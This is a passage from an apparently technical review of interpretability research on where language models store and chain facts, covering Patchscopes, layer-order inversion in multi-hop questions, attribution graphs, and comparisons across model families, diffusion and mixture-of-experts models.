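In all six models, the bridge appeared at the end of the first description before the answer appeared at the last word. However, Patchscopes failed to find the bridge there in 25% to 54% of correctly answered questions. The model may have represented the bridge in a form that Patchscopes cannot read, or computed the answer in another way.

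Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared about three layers later for these questions than for those answered correctly. This suggested that the model was resolving the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same word and reran the model from there. At least one such back-patch produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word.

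This agrees with the evidence from planted facts that a fact stored too low in the model is little use as a second step. The success rate is an upper bound, though, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and some of them could produce a common answer by chance.

### Chains of three and four facts

Two-hop questions are a limited test of the hop-by-hop account because they have only one bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used MQuAKE, a benchmark of natural questions with two to four hops, each worded several ways. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. The model would have to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono, Japan and Tokyo.

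They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3 8B. They kept only questions for which the model answered both the chain and each of its individual facts correctly. The table also shows how many chains the model answered correctly out of those for which it got every individual fact right.

| Model | Hops | Questions traced | Chains correct, all facts known | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last word |
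|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 44% | Layer 4.35 | Layer 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 27% | Layer 3.60 | Layer 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 19% | Layer 5.37 | Layer 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 59% | Layer 4.61 | Layer 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 41% | Layer 4.08 | Layer 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 41% | Layer 5.61 | Layer 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer could be decoded at the last word from layer 4.24 on average, but the first bridge could be decoded at the subject only from layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It is hard to reconcile with the hop-by-hop account because an answer present at layer 4 cannot depend on a bridge that first appears at layer 5 or 6.

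The averages show this reversal in only one of the six rows. In GPT-J, the first bridge came before the answer at every chain length. The gap was about four layers on four-hop questions, but that figure is based on only 42 questions.

Liu and colleagues also found a different pattern at the last word, where later entities tend to appear before earlier ones. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the first bridge could be decoded there only from layer 19.43 onward. Biran and colleagues tested six models on two-hop questions, and in three of them the answer also appeared slightly before the bridge at the last word. This pattern doesn't contradict the hop-by-hop account, which places the first lookup at the subject.

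Counting individual questions in Llama 3 gives stronger evidence than the averages. Where both the first bridge and the final answer could be decoded, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions (95% interval 61% to 77%). The two-hop averages do not show this inversion. Both entities could be decoded in 116 of the 275 four-hop questions.

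### How much an early decoding shows

Vectors from the lowest layers carry little context, and the text a model writes from them is often close to random. Liu and colleagues note that this text tends to mention common entities such as countries and cities, which may match an entity in the chain by chance. They repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the original question. This shrank the gap on four-hop questions in Llama 3 from 1.37 layers to 0.17 (5.76 for the answer and 5.93 for the bridge). Filtering each question separately left a gap of 0.78 layers. The answer still came before the bridge with both filters, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the filtering.

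Taking the lowest successful layer makes the noise worse, because one lucky output is enough. If a common answer turns up by chance in a share p of outputs, the chance of at least one false match in n independent attempts is

P(false match) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a 32-layer model, the procedure of Biran and colleagues makes 32 × 3 = 96 attempts for each layer of the original question. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, the chance of at least one in the first five layers (480 attempts) is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or 38%. This is only an illustration, because the calculation assumes independent outputs and real outputs are not independent.

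False matches also affect bridges, but perhaps not equally. In the example above, a random output is more likely to contain "Tokyo" than "John Lennon". If longer chains end in a well-known place more often, false matches could make inversion look more common as the number of hops grows. Counting how often equally common wrong answers appear at the same layers would measure this effect.

Patchscopes can also detect an entity too late. A bridge entity that it first finds at layer 6 may have been present in earlier layers in a form it can't decode. The lowest successful layer is therefore an uncertain measure of when the model first represents an entity, even if the decoded text is correct.

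### Recall and extraction

To explain the inversions, Liu and colleagues extend the three-step account of how models recall single facts. They propose that the model accumulates information both across layers and across words. At a given word, higher layers add to what lower layers have retrieved. Context from earlier words also makes likely answers available at later words, even in shallow layers and before every bridge can be decoded. Attention in deeper layers then selects an answer.

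On this view, several routes contribute to the same prediction:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop route) × P(answer given that route) + P(direct recall) × P(answer given direct recall) + other routes

Models most likely answer many short questions one hop at a time, but when they take a shortcut, they recall the answer directly. Liu and colleagues compare early recall at the last word to intuition, because it may make an answer more likely without contributing to the earlier steps.

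To test whether the model uses this early information, they reversed causal tracing: they inserted one corrupted vector at a time into a normal run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, corrupting shallow vectors at the last few words lowered the probability more than corrupting vectors at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, corrupting vectors at the last words had a much weaker effect than corrupting those at the subject.

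In Llama 3, the final answer appears before the first bridge on average, yet the model depends less on the question's last words than GPT-J does, even though GPT-J's average layers follow the expected order. So being able to decode the answer early in Llama 3 is not good evidence that the model uses it early. The GPT-J interventions show that shallow vectors at the end of the question matter, but those vectors could carry information about the subject or the relation rather than the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of this early signal is a hypothesis.

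A more specific test would take the last word's vector from a shallow layer on a question with a different answer and insert it into the original run. If the model switched to the other answer even when the vectors at the subject stayed the same, that would show that the early signal influences the answer. If only corrupting the vector had an effect, the vector might just be needed to process the sentence.

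*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sequential process, based on MQuAKE questions in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. In this account, an unstated bridge activates "query neurons" in the feed-forward parts, which then activate "value neurons" that add information about the answer. Switching off 27 critical neurons reduced accuracy to 3.2%. This shows that the model needed those neurons, but not that each one carries out a particular hop.

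Yang and colleagues also used these neurons to choose which layers to edit. Performance fell by 16.51% when they left out the query layers and by 40.45% when they left out the value layers. This is indirect evidence about where the model normally chains facts, because edits can work in layers that tracing does not pick out. The layers for the two kinds of neuron were clearly separated in GPT-J but varied with the subject matter in Qwen3, so layer numbers may not transfer even if the sequential account is right.

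### Right answers without a chain

A correct answer to a natural multi-hop question is weak evidence that the model chained facts together. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly guess the United States from her nationality, or because it is a common answer.

Biran and colleagues filtered out some of these cases by removing parts of the question. If a model still named Yoko Ono when given "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the original question for that model. This catches answers that depend on only one part of the first description. It can miss an association between the whole description and the answer, such as one learned from a training sentence about the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.

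Even when a test excludes likely shortcuts, success depends strongly on the type of bridge. In 2024, the best models could combine more than 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. This may be because ordinary text often links a person or place to a country and then to a fact about that country, such as its capital or language, but less often links a person to another event through their birth year. That explanation would fit the symbolic experiments, in which the upper layers could look up a second fact only if it had completed a chain in training.

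A localisation study that keeps only correct answers may describe the easiest kinds of chain. Biran and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling up to 100 correctly answered questions for each type of bridge. MQuAKE has many geographical relations, including nationality, continent and capital, so results from it may be less informative about chains through dates or other numbers.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

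*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-hop answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin.

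Their method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable approximation made of 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature promotes other features and the answer. The approximation keeps the original attention patterns and includes error terms for what the features do not reproduce.

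In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas.

Because the graph describes an approximation, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
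| Suppress the "capital" features | Features that promote naming a capital weaken, while Texas features barely change |
| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California swap is the most direct evidence for a bridge. The prompt still mentions Dallas, but the model gives the capital of the inserted state. This shows that changing the bridge can predictably change the answer, which decoding "Texas" from a vector does not show.

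The swaps don't show how much the model normally relies on each route, because a strong enough intervention could override the shortcut even if the shortcut usually contributes a lot. Some swaps with places other than US states also needed larger changes, perhaps because those places fit the rest of the computation less well.

The Dallas result supports both the bridge step of the hop-by-hop account and the idea that several routes contribute to one answer. It does not test layer-order inversion, which is most common in longer chains. Lindsey and colleagues chose the example from their successes and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it does not show what determines which earlier words the model attends to.

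### Longer chains in newer models

Frontier models now answer many multi-hop questions about real facts without writing out any steps. One set of questions limits guessing by linking facts that have little to do with each other, such as a person's age at death and the chemical element with that atomic number. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
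|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the tested models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge does not explain such failures in Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions, and 96.8% of the chains when it could write out its reasoning. The Gemini result is less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. The test rejected any response that returned reasoning, but Gemini could have reasoned without returning it.

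The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with filler after the question, namely the numbers from 1 to 300. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. In a standard transformer, filler adds token positions but no layers, so it does not let the model run a longer sequence of lookups before it answers. The gain may come from extra chances to retrieve or combine facts in parallel. If so, running out of layers is only part of the reason chains fail, and examining only the subject and the last word of the question could miss some of the retrieval.

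Such chaining may appear only late in a model's development. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, the largest models did slightly better than guessing on chains stated in the prompt, but adding 500 tokens of background text mostly removed that advantage. Combining different types of layer did not make the models reliable either.

GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can handle longer chains than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the shortest question starts from Belgrade and goes through the inventor its airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with a description that starts from the Danube, then replace the Danube with one that starts from Ulm, and so on.

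| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Each score comes from 20 or 50 attempts at the same question, with no reported reasoning tokens, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how it would do on a broad sample. Accuracy falls as the chain grows, but the models may skip some steps, for example by associating Einstein with both Ulm and the Danube in a single step.

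Outside analysts describe Astra as a looped transformer, the kind of design that helped Zhang and colleagues' small model chain facts. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping, and accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right. Tracing the bridge entities in looped and standard models trained on the same data would show whether looping changes where the models retrieve the later facts.

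## Other model families and larger models

Ordinary transformers differ in size, training data and the details of their layers, though looping is a larger change of design than most. Most localisation studies test only a few models, usually with 8 billion weights or fewer. Whether a finding holds in another model depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism.

### Five ways for mechanisms to match

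Trott proposes five axes along which the mechanisms of two models might correspond. The last column applies each one to facts.

| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job, wherever they are | Both have parts that add facts about a subject |
| Positional | The layer or relative depth of those parts | Both add the facts about a third of the way up |
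| Developmental | When the parts emerge in training | Both begin to do this after 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How the parts interact with others | In both, later attention extracts what these parts add |
| Configurational | Where the parts lie in the space of possible weights, or their geometry | In both, the weights involved have a similar structure |

A functional match is the minimum, and a match on the other axes gives researchers more reason to believe they have found one mechanism rather than two different solutions to the same problem.

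Trott tested two of the axes on something much simpler than recalling a fact: attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. The test gave each head a score:

score = average attention from each token to the token just before it

Trott scored 36 Pythia models at 16 points in training. The models came in four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and each size had nine versions trained on the same data from different random seeds.

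The heads emerged at a very consistent point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over training. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads' scores rose faster and higher.

The position of the strongest heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Their positions varied more between model sizes, with only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

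If such a simple head can change layers when only the seed changes, there is little reason to expect a fact to be stored in the same layer across separately trained models. This evidence is indirect, because Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns without testing what they contribute to predictions, and the location of fact retrieval may be more or less stable than the location of these heads.

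The result also matters for comparisons between families. Developers usually release one model of each size, so a difference between two models could come from the seed rather than the design. The film study has this problem because it tested only one model from each family. It found strong recall at the last word in Gemma and Llama but not in GPT-2 XL or Pythia. A pattern that recurs in several separately trained members of a family is better evidence of a difference between families.

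### Early attention in Qwen

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns by comparing 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 124 million to 14 billion weights. They ran three tests on each model at the last token of the subject, using 100 CounterFact sentences that the model completed correctly.

**Restoration** is ordinary causal tracing applied to the output of one attention or feed-forward part at a time. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early feed-forward parts had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, early attention also had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer.

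In their **severing** test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector but froze one kind of part in its corrupted state. If the restored vector loses its effect, the model needed that part to use the vector. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each part's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Effect lost, attention severed | Effect lost, feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
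| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention matters least in the two models where restoration had made it look most important. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness of severing. Attention moves information between words, so the information may take another path when one is severed. A feed-forward part works on a single word, so severing it leaves no other path.

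They therefore ran a third test, **knockout**, which sets a part's output to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Knocking out early feed-forward parts greatly reduced this count in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, knocking out early attention also caused a large drop. The researchers conclude that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on feed-forward parts to recall facts.

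### Recalling a fact or reading a name?

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the ROME work, reports the same conflict in GPT-J. The earliest attention layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, but severing attention changed little. The paper suggests another explanation: early attention recognises the subject's name and joins its tokens together, while feed-forward layers recall the facts.

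On this reading, the two tests don't conflict. Suppose the subject is "Space Needle". In the restoration test, the clean output of early attention carries the word "Space" to the end of the name, and the feed-forward parts in later layers can then look up the landmark. In the severing test, the restored vector may already contain the whole name, so corrupting attention afterwards does little harm, but corrupting the feed-forward parts still prevents the lookup.

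The knockout test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that can't join "Space" to "Needle" will produce fewer words related to the landmark, whichever part stores the facts about it.

Choe and colleagues have better evidence from 100 sentences with single-token subjects. Qwen's early attention still had a strong effect when there were no name tokens to join together, so joining them can't be the whole explanation. But attention at a single-token subject can still draw on the words before it and on the subject token itself. When it draws on the subject token, it transforms the vector at one position, much as a feed-forward part does. That transformation could produce the effect without attention storing the fact.

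Qwen may also differ from older models only in degree. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that early attention mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, and suggested that it might play a larger role in storing facts in those two models.

A model's family is only a rough guide to which parts matter, because there are exceptions within the families as well. Early attention made a significant contribution in GPT-2 Large. In Llama 3.2 3B, knocking out early attention caused a clear drop, even though restoring it had shown no clear effect. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

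Choe and colleagues could not trace the difference to one design choice. They compared feed-forward width, number of attention heads, attention type, tokeniser and vocabulary size. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B are similar on several of these measures but gave different results. They suspect that a combination of design and training explains the difference.

The results for the DeepSeek models give more reason to expect the findings to carry over. These are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its R1 model, and they generally kept the pattern of the model they started from. This suggests that further training need not change which parts of a model recall facts from pretraining, but it does not show where a model stores facts it learns during further training.

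### Two sites in a different kind of model

Masked diffusion models are a harder test because they don't process text from left to right. They start with masked words and fill them in over several steps. Attention can use words on both sides, so the vector at the subject can contain information from the words after it, which is impossible in an ordinary language model.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced two of these models and two ordinary ones of similar size. They started from 1,209 facts and kept those that each model predicted correctly. Because the noise did different amounts of damage in different models, they measured the share of it that a restored vector repaired:

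share repaired = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

All four models had the same two sites. One was at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, where feed-forward parts had the largest effect. The other was at the answer position in the upper layers, where attention dominated. The table shows the highest average share repaired at the early site for the facts each model predicted with the least and the most confidence.

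| Model | Type | Least confident third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 17.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 33.6% | 52.6% |

The early site was in the same place in the diffusion models, but restoring it repaired much less. This gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts that the paired models predicted with similar probability, so differences in confidence don't explain it. They infer that recall is spread over more layers and positions in diffusion models. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on knocking out feed-forward parts, located the early site in much the same layers of LLaDA and Dream.

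LLaDA is stronger evidence of transfer than Dream because it was trained from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the site. In three other pairs of models, five of the six also had their strongest early effect at the last subject token. The exception was a small diffusion model based on GPT-2, whose strongest early effect was at the first subject token.

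Park and Jo's results for Qwen2.5 7B differ from Choe and colleagues' conclusion. Park and Jo found that early attention contributed, but less than the feed-forward parts. One possible reason for the difference is that Park and Jo restored ten layers at a time, while Choe and colleagues describe restoring individual layers. A ten-layer window combines many small feed-forward contributions but adds little to an attention effect concentrated in one layer. The two studies also used different facts, and Park and Jo used a version of Qwen finetuned to follow instructions.

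Both studies provide evidence that the last subject token is an important position for recall in Qwen, but they differ on which part of the model contributes most there. The evidence for the position is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular part.

### Predicting a layer from relative depth

In GPT-2 XL, the early site that Meng and colleagues found peaked around layer 15 of 48, or 31% of the way up. If relative depth transfers, the site in another model should be near

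predicted layer = (15 / 48) × number of layers

For a 28-layer Qwen model, this gives 8.75, or about layer 9. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, Choe and colleagues found attention's effect concentrated in the fourth layer, 14% of the way up. The prediction is about five layers too high, and it is for feed-forward parts, whereas the concentrated effect was in attention. Using layer 15 unscaled would have been eleven layers too high.

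This comparison is a little unfair because one peak is for whole vectors and the other is for attention outputs. Park and Jo's best layers for editing offer another check. They moved a four-layer window through each model and chose the position where edits worked best on the original and reworded prompts.

| Model | Layers | Predicted layer | Best layers for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8.75 | 7–10 |
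| Dream 7B | 28 | 8.75 | 4–7 |
| LLaDA 8B | 32 | 10 | 4–7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 1–4 |

The prediction is right for Qwen2.5 7B and wrong for the other three models. The table can't establish where the models recall facts, because editing worked well across a broad range of layers and the best layers for editing are often not those that tracing picks out. It does show that relative depth in GPT-2 XL correctly points to the lower part of other models but is little help in identifying a particular layer, so a researcher would still have to measure each model to choose one.

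Relative depth predicts layers better within the Llama 3 family. For two-hop questions, the earliest layer at which Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity averaged 8.9 in the 8-billion-weight model, which has 32 layers. Scaling that to the 80 layers of the 70-billion-weight model predicts layer 22.3, and the measured average was 27.1. For the final answer, decoded at the last word, the prediction is 33.8 and the measured average was 30.7. These errors of three to five layers are small in an 80-layer model, and using the smaller model's layer numbers without scaling would have given errors of about 17 or 18. However, these decoding results are noisy and don't show that the model uses the decoded entities.

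### Above 30 billion weights

There is very little evidence about where models with more than 30 billion weights recall facts. The largest model on which Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing was GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. Researchers have looked for entities layer by layer in only a few larger models. One is the 70-billion-weight Llama model, where they decoded vectors instead of using causal tracing.

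In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues used activation patching on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to find how it chooses the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They showed that the method could work on a model of that size, but they studied how the model turns an answer into a letter, not how it recalls the fact behind the answer.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced real facts in two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The model therefore does much less computation per token than an ordinary model of the same total size. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its about 30 billion weights for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B uses about 13 billion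 of about 47 billion.

The researchers measured how strongly a model preferred the true answer to a false one:

preference = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

The scores are the model's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer was "Virginia" and the false one was "Milan". After adding noise to the subject, Lu and colleagues restored clean feed-forward outputs at the last word. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model, and another 128 to test the choice.

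| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 32 |
| Experts per layer, and number used per token | 128, 8 | 8, 2 |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring the whole feed-forward output | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert compared with other active experts | 0.40 better | 0.18 worse |

In Qwen3, a single expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Inserting its output from a different fact didn't help, so the effect depended on the particular fact. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert, but the two together restored the layer's effect and did better than other pairs. The claim that one expert is responsible for recall would therefore hold partly in Qwen3 and fail in Mixtral.

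The best layers were also at different depths, 92% of the way up in Qwen3 and 59% in Mixtral. Mixtral's peak was broad, and layer 21 did slightly better than layer 19 on the test facts. Restoring the Qwen3 expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction. The study examined only the last word, so it does not show whether either model has the early site at the subject. Lu and colleagues do not attribute the contrast to the number of experts because the two models differ in many other ways.

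### A location that stays put as models grow

The most systematic comparison across model sizes concerns a model's judgement about its own knowledge. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a factual question correctly, then used causal tracing to find which layers restored the original yes-or-no judgement.

In all six models tested, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, the signal was strongest about two thirds of the way up the layers. In the 7-billion-weight model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six versions of the judgement prompt, although that check used only 40 questions.

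This is good evidence that relative depth can carry over within a family, even when one model is 64 times the size of another, but it doesn't show that the same is true of fact retrieval. Restoring the question's words had its largest effect in early and middle layers, while the late signal came mainly from the words after the question. Those words are close to where the model gives its judgement, so a late peak there is less surprising than a stable location at the subject would be.

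Fu and colleagues also compared which weights changed when they finetuned Qwen2.5 7B. Training on facts changed the lower and middle layers most, while training on the judgement changed mainly the upper layers. In the film study, however, the last quarter of the layers mattered most for recalling new facts at the last word in Gemma and Llama. Both results can be right, because a large change in a weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the answer. Grafting the finetuned layers back into the original Qwen model would show which changes affect the answer.

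### Small synthetic models as predictors

*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* tests whether comparisons of model designs in small models trained on synthetic data predict how those designs compare in larger models trained on ordinary text. The earlier synthetic experiments used models with fewer than 100 million weights. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text.

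One of the designs adds Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it:

new vector = h₀ + w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

Here h₀ is the vector at the current token, h₁ to h₃ are the vectors at the three previous tokens, and the model learns separate weights w for each entry of the vectors. The experiments also included linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. The table compares four predictions with the results at two scales of ordinary training.

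| Prediction from small synthetic models | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion weights, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more complex one | Differences within the noise | Confirmed |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from the prompt | Gap present but less convincing | Confirmed |
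| Linear models learn multi-hop questions more slowly than transformers | All models failed | Not testable, since no model reliably beat guessing |

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, transformers with 8 billion weights and Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match the best final score of those without Canon layers. The medium-sized experiments had seemed to contradict the synthetic ones, but they were too small to detect the differences. Other studies of whether findings transfer could be misled in the same way.

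All 64 models were trained on a collection of web text that Nvidia had partly rewritten with language models. In Nvidia's own tests, models with 8 billion weights scored 3 to 7 points higher after training on this collection than after training on two others that had only been filtered. This fits the earlier work on invented biographies, in which varied wording helped models recall facts, but the collections differ in more than their wording.

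These results show that findings about design can transfer from small synthetic models to larger ones. They don't show where the larger models retrieve facts, because Allen-Zhu compared scores and training curves without tracing any model's internal computation. A design could keep its advantage at every size even if different layers produced it. The 16 finished transformers are public and would suit a test of where facts are retrieved, because they come in three sizes, with and without Canon layers, and were trained on the same text. Researchers could use a small model trained on biographies to predict which layer retrieves facts, then trace real facts in all 16.

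The multi-hop prediction remains open because the larger models did so badly on the two-hop test. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then says which of them shares a birth year with each of three new people. For example, it might say that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob shares her birth year, and the model must then give Bob's. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

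Transformers with 8 billion weights scored about 50%, and every other model scored within 5 points of guessing. With 1,000 questions per test, the standard error at 50% is about 1.6 points, so the higher score isn't due to chance. Adding background text removes most of the advantage. When that text is absent, length and reading ability don't explain the failures, since all the models scored at least 99% when a short prompt stated the birth year directly.

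Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could chain invented facts from a prompt. The test measures only chaining, because the prompt supplies all the facts, and the result suggests that 8 billion weights can be enough for it. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models of that size, so the amount of training may matter as much as the number of weights.
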